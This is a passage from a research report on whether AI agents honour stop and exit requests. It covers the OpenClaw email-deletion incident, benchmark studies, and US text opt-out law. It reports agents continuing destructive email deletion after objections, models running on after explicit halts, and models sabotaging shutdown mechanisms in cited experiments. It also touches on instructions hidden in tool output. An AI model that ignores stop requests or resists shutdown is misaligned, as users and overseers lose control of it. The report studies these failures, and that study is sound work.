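Yue doesn't mention in her posts which version she was running. She probably had the old check, because the documentation that OpenClaw changed along with the code had listed the same six words.

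### Where the other messages went

A listed word immediately ended the current run, which is the agent's work on one request. It also cleared any messages waiting behind that run and stopped any helper agents the run had started.

OpenClaw treated everything else as an ordinary message. Copies of its queue documentation from before and after the incident, including one in the openskynet project, list the same default setting for messages that arrive during a run. That setting, "collect", held the messages until the run ended and then gave them to the model together as one new turn. With that setting, the model would have received Yue's question and all three of her objections only after it finished its run.

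According to the same documentation, OpenClaw also turned on the chat app's "typing" indicator, if it had one, as soon as a message entered the queue. A user who saw it could reasonably have thought that the agent was dealing with a message that was still waiting in the queue.

The documentation establishes the default setting, but it does not show that Yue's messages sat in the queue. That inference assumes that she had not changed the setting and that the agent was still on the same run at 6:03. She may instead have chosen the "steer" setting, which passes messages to the model during a run, and the model may have received her objections and carried on. Her posts fit either explanation.

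This makes the incident poor evidence on whether language models obey requests to stop. OpenClaw's standing instructions require the model to obey them, but it can't obey a message that is still in a queue. Testing whether models obey requires controlled conditions in which researchers know what the model received. One incident also can't show how often this happens, particularly when news of it spread because of the victim's job.

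The incident shows that someone can send three plain requests in three minutes without using any of the accepted phrases. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that Yue called it a rookie mistake, made after earlier tests had led her to trust the agent. But she was not a typical beginner, and most users are probably less likely than she was to know the stop words.

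### The repair

OpenClaw's developers added 14 phrases to the original six, including "please stop", "stop the agent", "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The last two are Yue's own words, so her incident very likely prompted the change, though the code contains no reference to her. The new check also ignores punctuation at the end of a message, reduces repeated spaces to one, and treats a curly apostrophe like a straight one. Many phones type the curly kind, so without that last rule "stop don’t do anything" would not have matched the phrase on the list.

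The change came with automated tests, which check what the software accepts and rejects. One test had required OpenClaw to reject "stop please". The developers removed that requirement and added one to reject "do not do that", Yue's first objection.

They reversed this before the next release. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records an intermediate change that added stop words in nine other languages but not yet "do not do that". The notes for version 2026.2.24 list the phrase as accepted (OpenClaw, 2026). The Openclaw Newsletter announced that version by February 25, two days after Yue's post.

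| Yue's message | Original check | First repair | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match | No match |
| "Do not do that" | No match | No match, as the test required | Match |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Match | Match |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Match | Match |

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English phrases and mentions common stop words in eight other languages. The list includes "do not do that" and "halt" but no longer includes "wait".

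OpenClaw gives no reason for this. It may be because people usually say "wait" to ask for a pause, whereas a stop command ends the run and clears the queue. The word may also still work, because the documentation has never listed every phrase the code accepts. In February, the code accepted "stop dont do anything", without the apostrophe, but the documentation did not list that spelling.

A message that matches nothing on the list now has a better chance of reaching the model in time. Since version 2026.4.29, OpenClaw's default setting has been "steer", which delivers a new message to the model at the next break between its steps if the run can accept one, and otherwise when the run ends. But according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, steering does not interrupt a tool that is already running. If the agent has started a single command that deletes every old email in an inbox, the command may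 finish before the model receives "Please leave my email alone".

Even when the agent recognizes a stop request, background processes it has started may keep running. According to the current instructions, users should ask the agent to end these with a separate command. That is a lot to expect of someone whose mail is disappearing, and it relies on the agent they are trying to stop.

### Exact matching and the growing list

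According to OpenClaw's release notes, the software still uses "strict standalone matching". This check is fast and predictable, and it works even when the model is busy or has misunderstood the task, which is an argument for keeping stop controls outside the model. Developers can also test every phrase on the list, which they can't do with a language model's judgment.

Exact matching also causes few accidental stops. A keyword search would end the run if a user wrote "Wait until Friday before you send that", and an hour of work might be lost.

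But the check is equally strict whether the agent is drafting a poem or deleting mail. During a bulk deletion, any reasonable check would treat "Stop don't do anything" as a request to stop. A looser check would be easier to justify if it only paused the run and kept the queue.

Adding phrases after a failure is easy, and other users may well type the same words as Yue, but many other wordings remain. Five openings (nothing, "please", "no", "hey", "OK"), six verbs ("stop", "halt", "abort", "quit", "cancel", "pause") and ten endings (nothing, "it", "that", "now", "right now", "everything", "deleting", "immediately", "the agent", "please") combine into 300 short messages, and OpenClaw's documented list contains six of them. People don't use all 300 equally often, and a bare "stop" is probably more common than most, so the list covers more than 2% of real requests. It still lacks "stop it",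 "stop now" and "cancel", as well as "don't do that", which is Yue's first objection with a contraction.

OpenClaw's documented list has no entry for "stop stop stop", which someone might naturally type in a panic. Another agent, GoClaw, handles repetition with a rule instead of more entries. According to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the default phrase is "STOP" in any mix of upper and lower case, and repeating the word also works. GoClaw also lets users choose their own phrases, which helps those who set them before an emergency and remember them during one.

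A list that grows after failures also depends on who reports them. Yue's post spread widely, and two days later OpenClaw accepted all three of her objections. A user with no audience who typed "cancel everything" and lost some files may have told nobody, in which case the developers would have had no reason to add the phrase.

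## Controlled tests of whether language models recognize and obey exit requests

An exit request that matches no listed phrase can still work if the language model receives it, understands it and obeys it. The available controlled tests measure understanding, stopping and handoff separately, and researchers designed most of them for other purposes.

### Statements that are really requests

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested whether 12 language models could tell when a plain statement does more than inform. They wrote 240 short Korean scenes in pairs. Both scenes in a pair end with the same sentence, but the speaker means something different by it in each. In one scene, somebody getting ready to go out asks about the weather and is told "It's nice outside". In the other, somebody says this to a spouse who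 has been lying on the couch all day, to suggest going out.

The models picked the speaker's intention from four options, including the literal and the indirect reading, so random guessing would score 25%. Fifty-two South Koreans aged 20 to 30 took the same test. The indirect meaning was a request or suggestion in a third of the pairs, and a promise or an expression of feeling, such as praise, in the rest.

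| | Speaker meant the statement literally | Speaker meant something else | Speaker meant a request or suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-large | 83.6% | 55.6% | 37.5% |
| Solar | 84.4% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% | 36.7% | 19.2% |

The last column is part of the one before it. The table leaves out GPT-4, which came second overall, because the paper lists the same three scores for it as for Mistral-small, and those scores don't fit GPT-4's average.

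Mistral-large and Solar were better than people at literal statements but much worse at hidden requests. A system with that tendency would miss many exit requests and trigger few false exits. Claude 3 Opus recognized far more of the hidden requests, but it also read hidden meanings into more of the plain statements. A test made up only of hints would have shown the tendency to miss requests but not the tendency to read hidden meanings into plain statements.

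Statements of fact were harder to recognize as requests than statements of opinion. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and gave the opinion "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized a request. When a restaurant employee told people in line "It's sold out", a statement of fact that the researchers intended as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, every person and every model took it as information. Since all 52 native speakers rejected the official answer, it is probably wrong, and a perfect score on this test would not mean perfect understanding. The difference still matters for exits because many exit hints are statements of fact, such as "My daughter usually does this for me".

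Koo and colleagues also had four of the models explain the speaker's intention in their own words. Claude 3 Opus's score on this version is 65% in the abstract but 90.37 in the results table, so the multiple-choice scores are safer evidence. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Strong hints and weak ones

In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on READI, a benchmark of 57 Korean and 45 English items. Each item has a picture of a social situation, a remark by someone in it, and four possible intentions behind the remark. They graded the remarks using the directness scale from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project and split hints into two levels. A strong hint mentions something connected with the request, whereas a mild hint does not and takes at least two steps of inference to understand.

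| Level | Illustration | GPT-5.2, English | Gemini 3, English | Average of eight models, English | Average of eight models, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | 93% | 93% | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 100% | 100% | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 53% | 87% | 45% | 50% |

In English, the models did about as well on strong hints as on customary polite forms, but their scores fell sharply on mild hints. In Korean, their scores had already fallen on strong hints. Each English level has only about 15 items, so a single answer changes a model's score by almost seven points. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on mild hints comes from five items.

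The averages also include several small open models that did badly throughout. Gemini 3, which scored 83% on mild hints in Korean, is a better guide to what a strong model could do at the time. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

The most common mistake was to treat the remark as a description of the situation and miss the request in it. For example, when a customer says "I've been at this for an hour," a chatbot might apologize for the delay and carry on.

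Kim and colleagues meant the pictures to be essential, and checked this by shuffling them so that each remark appeared with an unrelated picture. Gemini 3's English score fell from 93% to 80%, and GPT-5.2's from 82% to 73%. The pictures helped, but the models could answer most of the English items from the remark and the four options alone. Kim and colleagues did not give the test to people, so the 45% on mild hints cannot be compared with a human score. Judging by Koo's evidence, people would also have made some mistakes.

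Neither study tests exit requests directly. The speakers in them want someone to open a window or take a parking space, and none are trying to stop a machine or get away from one. The question also prompts the model to look for a purpose behind the remark, but an agent in the middle of a task gets no such prompt.

### Telling a running agent to stop

Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents act on a request to stop in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* The experiments use a proposed standard message that a server can show to AI agents, much as websites use robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. One version is a request not to start. Another, the halt, is for agents that are already running. It states that the operation has been halted and that the agent should "issue no further commands", report what it has done, and return control to its operator.

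The agent had the routine task of checking a server's disk space, memory, system load and busiest programs, then writing a summary. After its first or second command, the halt appeared either at the end of that command's output or in a new message in the conversation. A run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no further commands.

| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that acknowledged the halt |
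|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later repeat | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, essentially the rest of the job. When the halt was in the conversation, they tended to finish the job and write the summary before mentioning the halt, sometimes with an apology. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. It completed all ten runs that had no halt, so it was not simply prone to stopping early.

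An early version of the scoring counted acknowledgements by searching the agents' answers for words including "recuse", the name of the standard. The test account was called "recuse-demo", so the search found an acknowledgement in a run that had contained no halt. Munirathinam noticed the impossible result and tightened the rule. Keyword spotting makes the same kind of error when it treats "How do I stop a standing order?" as a request to stop.

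Attackers can hide instructions in web pages, files and command output, so there are good reasons for an agent not to obey everything it finds there. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the halt message to manipulate an agent. An agent that ignores a halt in command output may therefore be doing what its developers want, but never mentioning the halt to the user is harder to defend.

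A halt request made in the conversation is much closer to a user typing "stop", and the models did worse on it. They recognized the request but carried on every time. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, were tested this way, and with no stops in twenty runs, the true stopping rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Continuing was also easy to excuse, because the two or three remaining commands only read information and finishing did no damage. Munirathinam accepts that some agents may have been wrapping up rather than disregarding the halt, although the standard explicitly rules out finishing the task as a reason to continue. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that completes a harmless check after being told to halt would stop deleting mail.

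Whether a model obeyed a request not to start did not reliably predict whether it would obey a request to stop. In a separate test, the server's opening banner told agents that automated access was prohibited. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, although it never stopped once a task was under way. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11 of 20. Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well after an agent has started, which is clearly true of the OpenAI models. Gemini obeyed more often after it had started, though with 20 runs in each test the difference could be chance.

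Munirathinam also summarizes two other experiments on related situations. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) warned models that their computer environment would shut down before they could finish their work. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of cases even when explicitly told to allow it. Zou and colleagues (2026) had users interrupt web-browsing agents to add to, change or withdraw part of a request, and found that even strong models had difficulty. Neither experiment quite tested a person asking an agent to stop, because the models in the first faced a shutdown and the users in the second mostly wanted the agent to do something different.

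### Taking the decision away from the model

Munirathinam then tried stopping agents through the harness. A small program read every tool result before the model did and ended the run as soon as it found the marker that begins a halt message. This experiment used a simulated task and six models, including the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Runs that stopped | Actions after the halt |
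|---|---|---|
| Harness ends the run | 120 of 120 | 0 |
| Model decides | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |

The program also didn't end any of the 60 runs that contained no halt. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the program ends the run whenever it finds a marker, even if the task is unfinished. The experiment mainly confirms that the mechanism works with six real models, including when they call several tools at once.

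When the decision to stop was left to the model, 28 runs stopped, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most five of 20 runs, so the failure also occurs in models released after 2024. But every halt instruction in this experiment appeared in a tool result, where a cautious model has some reason to ignore it, so the results don't show what Claude Sonnet 5 would do if a user typed "stop".

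The harness program depends on fixed wording even more strictly than OpenClaw's stop list does, because it looks for a machine-readable code that no user would ever type. Something else has to recognize that "Please leave my email alone" is a request to stop before a program like this one can enforce it. Munirathinam's result doesn't solve that recognition problem.

### Transfers in simulated phone calls

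Recent tests of customer-service agents come close to measuring whether callers who ask for a person reach one, but do not measure it.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight or resolving an IT problem. Each caller is a simulated user with a synthetic voice, a personality, a goal and a decision tree that settles its choices in advance. For example, a caller might accept an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra. The calls are comparable because every agent faces a caller who wants the same thing.

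Under the rules for ending a call, a caller may hang up once the agent has started a transfer to a live agent, but not in the same turn as asking for the transfer, since the agent would have no chance to respond. A decision tree could also have a caller turn down a transfer, which would be a useful test for false exits.

Bogavelli and colleagues have no measure of how many callers asked for a person or how many got one. They score accuracy by whether the agent left the company's database in the right state, kept to the facts and policies, and pronounced details such as confirmation codes correctly. They score the caller's experience by whether the conversation made progress, the answers were short enough to follow by ear, and the agent spoke at the right moments. Other measures include login success and speech recognition.

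A transfer error can still lower an agent's score indirectly. If an agent transfers a caller who only wanted to change flights, the booking doesn't change and the call fails. Booking the wrong flight would also make the call fail, so the score doesn't show which error occurred.

The simulated callers often ended calls incorrectly. In a check of four of the systems, the researchers had to rerun 12% of calls because the simulated caller made errors. The most common error was hanging up too soon, which happened in 64% of the calls that their check of caller behavior rejected. For instance, a caller might give the agent information and hang up before the agent could use it. Studies that measure exits with simulated users therefore need to check that those users end calls at the right time.

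### A bank's 90% and who defined it

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports how well an agent recognizes the need for a handoff. The study comes from NatWest, the British bank whose researchers also tested accents. The agent chats with customers who report a suspicious payment and sorts each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A second language model monitors for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer who wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability, and then directs the customer to a better route, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

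For the main handoff situations, this model's precision and recall both exceeded 90%. Precision is the share of triggered handoffs that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the model triggered. Reporting both is good practice because a system could reach perfect recall by transferring everyone.

The bank decided what counted as correct. Atreya and colleagues measured accuracy with a set of "conditional trigger phrases", each tied to an appropriate handoff. They don't list the phrases or say how many there were or who chose them. No customer judged whether the handoff was what they had wanted. An accuracy of 90% would be a strong result if the phrases included hints like "I can't cope with this", but unimpressive for a language model if they were mostly direct, such as "I want to end this chat".

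The mix of messages in the test also affects precision. Suppose that half of the test messages called for a handoff and that precision and recall were both 90%. The model would then have triggered a handoff for 10% of the messages that didn't need one. If only 50 of every 1,000 real messages call for a handoff, the same model would catch 45 of them but also trigger 95 false handoffs among the other 950. Only about a third of its handoffs would be correct.

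The bank used about 3,000 simulated customers, built from records of real phone calls, to test how well the agent sorted cases. Expert staff and a language model also rated conversations. They agreed on 79% to 92% of ratings for matters such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and for whether the customer was likely to be frustrated. With yes-or-no ratings, 60% agreement can be little better than chance. This is a reason for caution about systems that use detected frustration to trigger a handoff, as Fin and Alibaba's monitoring software do.

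### Complaints with no person to ask for

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents ServiceBench, which has 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery companies. A simulated customer complains, and the tested model replies as the company's service agent. Another model then scores the fairness of the process, the outcome and the agent's treatment of the customer. The researchers also record whether the customer accepted the result, whether they gave up, and how much money the agent offered as goodwill.

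They do not score requests for a person. The agent's instructions cover apologies, refunds, compensation and goodwill credit, but include no way to transfer the customer to somebody else. A customer's demand for a manager would affect the scores only if it changed the fairness ratings or the customer gave up.

The benchmark includes complaints about being unable to reach live support. This was among the ten complaint types that the models handled worst, with an average fairness score of 2.67 out of 5.

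The share of customers who gave up was between 1% and 5% for GPT-5, depending on the industry, and between 39% and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are useful evidence of how often conversations fail, but they combine customers who wanted a human with customers who wanted a bigger refund.

In one of the published conversations, GPT-5, as the agent, seems to miss a customer's attempt to leave. It has promised an explanation of a failed hotel booking within two business days, and the customer is content to wait, but the agent keeps asking for details. When the customer writes "I already gave the main details", the agent apologizes for the extra questions and asks another one. The customer then says they don't want "a long back-and-forth", and one turn later the agent asks yet another question. The customer never said "stop" or "goodbye", but a person would probably have let them go several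 turns earlier. Ng and colleagues criticize the agent for asking too many questions, but their scoring has no category for a customer who was trying to leave. The conversation ends with the customer agreeing to wait, which fits the benchmark's definition of a successful agreement.

### When the model is the one with doubts

Other studies test whether a model hands a decision to a person when it is unsure of its own answer. They also call this "escalation", so readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about exit requests.

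In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the decision to a human. If a human's time costs *c*<sub>h</sub> and a wrong action costs *c*<sub>w</sub>, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

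1 − *c*<sub>h</sub> / *c*<sub>w</sub>.

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

The models' actual thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the better choice in 64.7% of cases at first, and in 87.1% when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer.

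The formula resembles the earlier one for acting on a possible exit request, but it uses the probability that the model's answer is right instead of the probability that the user wants to leave. Suppose a bank's AI agent is 99% sure why a payment failed, and the customer writes "Could I talk to someone?" An agent that escalates only when its confidence in its answer is low would explain the failure instead of transferring the customer, even though the customer clearly wanted a person. No user asks for a person in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, so good results on them would not show that a model honors such requests.

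### The same request in different words

None of these seven studies keeps the situation the same and changes only the way the user asks to leave, so they can't show how much wording matters.

Koo and colleagues kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. This is a good test of whether a model uses context, but it can't show whether a politer version of the same request would have failed. In READI, the remarks become less direct from level to level, but the people, places and requests also change, so some of the drop on mild hints may come from harder situations rather than the wording.

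Munirathinam came closest to testing whether models respond differently to different wordings of the same request. One experiment changed only one word in the banner shown to agents, using "deny", "throttle" or "warn". No model withdrew in any of the 176 runs with "throttle" or "warn", but four of the five models withdrew in most of their runs with "deny". However, the three words ask for different things, so a different response to each is correct. The halt message had the same wording throughout, and Munirathinam lists a comparison of terse and polite versions as future work.

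The NatWest phrases may well have varied in directness, but Atreya and colleagues give no results for individual phrases. The overall figure could therefore come from a model that recognizes every direct request but misses half of the hints.

These tests can't show whether "Do not do that" would have worked less well than "stop" in the OpenClaw incident if all of Yue's messages had reached the model in time.

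## Rules and court rulings on which words count

American judges have had to decide whether somebody who wrote "I would like the text messages to stop" had validly asked a company to stop texting. The question arises under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law that generally requires companies to have a person's consent before sending automated calls or texts. People can withdraw their consent, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, has changed its position twice since 2015 on how they must do so.

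A lot of money can depend on whether the wording counts as a valid opt-out. A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful message, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Ten texts after a valid opt-out could therefore cost the sender $5,000 to $15,000, and a class action multiplies this by the number of recipients.

### From any reasonable wording to seven safe words

In 2015 the FCC decided that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable manner that clearly expressed their wish, and that companies could not require a particular method. In a dispute, a court had to consider all the circumstances, including whether the person could reasonably expect the request to get through and whether the company could have handled it without undue burden.

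The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers to Stop Robocalls* (2024) listed seven words and phrases that would always count as a request to stop when sent in reply to a text: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe". The list took effect in April 2025. OpenClaw originally accepted only "stop" from this list. Its six accepted words also included "exit" and "abort", which are not on the FCC's list.

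Other wording could still count under the 2024 rule. The sender had to honor any reply that a reasonable person would understand as an opt-out, and in a dispute the sender had to explain why the wording was not reasonable. Companies had asked to accept only the methods they chose. The FCC refused because this could put "a significant obstacle" in the way of people who wanted the messages to end.

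The FCC also lets senders ask about unclear requests. If someone who agreed to several kinds of message from a bank opts out, the bank can send one text confirming the opt-out and asking which kinds it covers. The text can't contain marketing or try to change the person's mind. If the person doesn't answer, the bank must apply the opt-out to all messages that need consent. Under a similar rule, a companion app could ask one neutral question after a goodbye, but "You're leaving already?" would probably break the rule.

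Senders had up to ten business days to comply. The FCC had proposed 24 hours, but companies persuaded it that they often couldn't act that fast. A limit of ten business days would be useless for stopping a running agent.

### Recipients who wrote full sentences

Jalen Epps signed up for texts from Earth Fare, a North Carolina company, in October 2016. Two days later she replied, "I would appreciate [it] if we discontinue any further texts". She sent four more requests over the next several weeks, including "I'm simply asking for texts to stop". The texts continued, and she sued.

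In *Jalen Epps v. Earth Fare, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed Epps's case over texts she had asked the company to stop sending. The company's message log showed 38 texts with the instruction "Text STOP to end", and a reply to each of her requests saying the system was "unable to recognize the command". The judge wrote that Epps had ignored a clear instruction without explanation, and that following it would have been no more work than sending "verbose requests". The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Jalen Epps v. Earth Fare, Inc.* (2018) because a one-word method was available, Epps had not explained why she didn't use it, and Earth Fare had told her that it did not understand her messages. The appeals ruling is not binding precedent.

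Four of Epps's five requests contained the word "stop", so a simple keyword search would have caught them. Earth Fare's software apparently needed the word on its own, as OpenClaw's did. But unlike Summer Yue, Epps learned each time that her request had failed, and she could see the correct word. She very likely could have stopped the texts.

An awkward consequence of the court's reasoning, though, is that the software's failure to understand her counted in the company's favor. If Earth Fare had bought a better recognizer, it would have had to stop texting her after the second message at the latest.

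Earth Fare called the lawsuit "manufactured". It pointed out that it had no stores within 2,000 miles of Los Angeles and that Epps had filed three other very similar suits within about a month. The district court noted those suits but did not rule on her motives.

Federal courts in New Jersey dismissed two suits over requests to stop text messages. Burr & Forman's *New Jersey Court Holds Text Revocation Must Follow Directions* describes the 2017 dismissal of a suit against the retailer Kohl's by a customer who had written, among other things, "Please do not send any further messages." In the other case, a plaintiff suing Edible Arrangements had sent ten long texts, most of them without the word "stop". According to Manatt's *Defendant's Revocation Method Was Reasonable, Ending Suit*, the judge thought a reasonable person would have tried "STOP" at some point, but allowed her to file again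 with an explanation.

Courts decided all three cases when people could supposedly opt out in any reasonable manner. In practice, people risked losing their case if they kept using their own words after a company had told them which word to use.

### "No stop" and "Don't text me anymore"

Later cases are less consistent. A woman in Florida replied "No stop" to marketing texts from a restaurant company. The company argued that she meant "don't stop", not "No, stop", and had therefore consented to more. In *Cassandra Bonair Bosley v. A Bradley Hospitality LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let her case go ahead. The meaning of the phrase made no difference to one of her two claims, because she had already received several texts without consenting to any. TCPAWorld's *NO STOP* (2025) quotes the court as finding the company's argument about the phrase "unpersuasive".

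In May 2026 a California court considered the case of a man who had written "Don't text me anymore". The judge said there was "ample and persuasive support" for the company's view that this request did not count, but refused to dismiss the case because the court could not consider the man's actual message at such an early stage. According to Steptoe's *Court Recommends That a TCPA Defendant Consider Filing a Rule 11 Motion*, the judge suggested that the company could instead seek an early ruling on the evidence or ask for sanctions against the plaintiff.

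A New York case from August 2026 involved an unclear message. David Tom replied "yes" to a debt-relief company's text, then wrote "Don't text me email me only" and explained that he was about to board a plane with no cell signal. TCPAWorld's *MASSIVE WIN!* (2026) reports that the court did not count this as an opt-out. Tom had not used the word "STOP", and he seemed to want email instead of texts only during the flight. The company stopped texting him within four days anyway, inside the ten-business-day limit.

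Steptoe is a law firm that defends companies, and TCPAWorld, a blog by defense lawyers, celebrated Tom's loss. Lawyers at both believe that many plaintiffs avoid "STOP" on purpose. TCPAWorld's *"NO", "EXIT", AND "I DO NOT WISH TO BE CONTACTED"* (2025) lists lawsuits over replies such as "no", "remove" and "cease and desist", and describes a man who replied "Exit" three times without trying "stop" or "unsubscribe".

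Some of these people very likely hoped to be ignored, since it is hard to think of another good reason to send ten long messages to a machine whose replies keep giving the one word to send. But "exit" is an ordinary command, and someone who thinks it is the right one may well repeat it. In another case on the list, the recipient replied only "S", and TCPAWorld admits that the company's own instructions seemed to invite this.

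Court records can't show how common either kind of person is, because someone who texts "please leave me alone", keeps getting messages and then blocks the number never appears in them.

### The 2026 rule lets companies choose

In the autumn of 2026 the FCC adopted the approach it had rejected two years earlier. The law firm Wiley explains the new order, FCC 26-67, in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). Since November 25, 2026, a company has been able to name one or more of three methods as the only way to opt out:

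- a voice command or key press during an automated call
- the seven standard words and phrases, in reply to a text
- a website or telephone number that the company provides

A company that chooses a method for stop requests must disclose it clearly in the call or text, and can then ignore requests made in any other way. If it names no method, it must honor any reasonable request.

| Reply to a text that ends "Text STOP to end" | 2015 standard | 2024 rule | 2026 rule, if the sender accepts only the standard words |
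|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "Unsubscribe" | Depends on the circumstances | Counts | Counts |
| "Exit" | Depends on the circumstances | Counts if a reasonable person would understand it as an opt-out | Sender can ignore it |
| "Please do not send any further messages" | Did not save the Kohl's customer's case | Counts if a reasonable person would understand it as an opt-out | Sender can ignore it |
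| "I'm simply asking for texts to stop" | Did not save Epps's case | Counts if a reasonable person would understand it as an opt-out | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the sentence combines one of the standard words with several other words. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft it published three weeks before the final order, describes this method as "using specific standardized words". A sender could take that to mean the word alone, while a recipient could reasonably say that they had used the word "stop", so courts will probably have to decide.

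Under the draft's wording, a company that names a website as its only opt-out method would not have to act on a text that says "STOP", the best-known opt-out. The FCC is still considering whether to require senders to accept opt-outs by reply.

Some calls and texts are still subject to separate rules. For example, prerecorded sales calls and some calls that don't require consent must offer an opt-out by voice or key press.

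The order also narrows what a request covers. If someone opts out of an informational message, such as a payment reminder, the company can apply the request to that category alone. An opt-out from marketing still ends all automated marketing from that company. The FCC was worried that customers who wanted fewer payment reminders would also lose fraud alerts. In a survey cited by the American Bankers Association, 62% of respondents were concerned that their bank would have to stop all messages after such a request.

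### What each side gains and loses

Banks told the FCC that they needed expensive new systems to recognize requests in nonstandard wording. Electric utilities said that unlimited variations in wording forced them to rely on employees, which was slower and increased the risk of breaking the rules. One industry group complained that litigants "intentionally bypass clear, simple, and automated opt-out instructions" so they can sue.

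The FCC accepted most of this. It argued that a fixed method would also help consumers, because companies would have more reason to offer automatic opt-outs and people would not have to wait for an employee to read their messages. It did not estimate the savings in dollars.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, supported exclusive opt-out methods if they were easy and automated, companies disclosed them "clearly and conspicuously", and the FCC limited companies to three approved choices. The final rule largely meets these conditions. The group also wanted every company to offer a way to opt out of all its messages at once, but the FCC has left that for a later decision.

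This concession from a consumer group may be smaller than it looks, because Epps and the New Jersey plaintiffs had lost their cases even when any reasonable wording was supposed to count. Courts often don't enforce people's right to use their own words, so a dependable "STOP" may well be worth more to most people.

The rule hurts people who don't notice the instruction, don't understand it, or answer a text as they would answer a person. When the FCC weighed costs and benefits, it considered people who might have to opt out several times and called that burden minimal, but it did not discuss people whose own words would no longer count. The rule does not require a company to tell people, as Earth Fare did, that their reply has failed. Somebody with limited English might therefore reply "no more please" to every text and never learn that the company is entitled to ignore it.

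The cost argument is also getting weaker. Reading free text once required employees or a specially trained classifier, but a current language model would easily classify "Please do not send any further messages" correctly. It would still make mistakes with messages like Tom's, but mistakenly removing someone from a marketing list does little harm. A customer who didn't mean to leave can sign up again, and the company could explain how in the one confirmation text it is allowed.

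### "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer"

The same problem arose earlier in American criminal law. Police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who asks for a lawyer, but many suspects ask indirectly.

In *Davis v. United States* (1994), a sailor suspected of beating another sailor to death said about an hour and a half into his interview, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The investigators asked whether he wanted one, he said no, and they continued. The Supreme Court ruled that they could, because police have to stop only if the suspect asks for a lawyer clearly enough that a reasonable officer would understand the request.

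The Court wanted a rule that officers could apply easily during an interview. If every ambiguous remark ended the questioning, police would lose interviews with suspects who did not want a lawyer. If officers had to work out what each suspect wanted, a wrong guess could make a confession unusable in court. The Court acknowledged that its rule might disadvantage people who don't ask clearly for a lawyer because of fear, intimidation or poor language skills, but it considered the warnings police must give before questioning to be their main protection.

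Janet Ainsworth, a law professor, argued against requiring suspects to ask for a lawyer in direct terms in *In a Different Register* (1993), when lower courts still disagreed about how clear a request had to be. People with little power, she wrote, often speak indirectly, hedging with words like "maybe" and "I think" or asking a question instead of making a demand. She argued that this was especially true of women and some ethnic minorities, and that a police interview makes almost anyone feel powerless. A rule that protects only direct speakers therefore fails many of the people who most need a lawyer.

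Her article is a legal argument based on research into language, not a test of suspects. The part about gender may not apply to machines, since gender did not predict how people spoke to the Edinburgh appointment system. The part about pressure seems more likely to apply, because a bank customer who fears losing money to a scam also has little power and may well say "maybe I should talk to someone".

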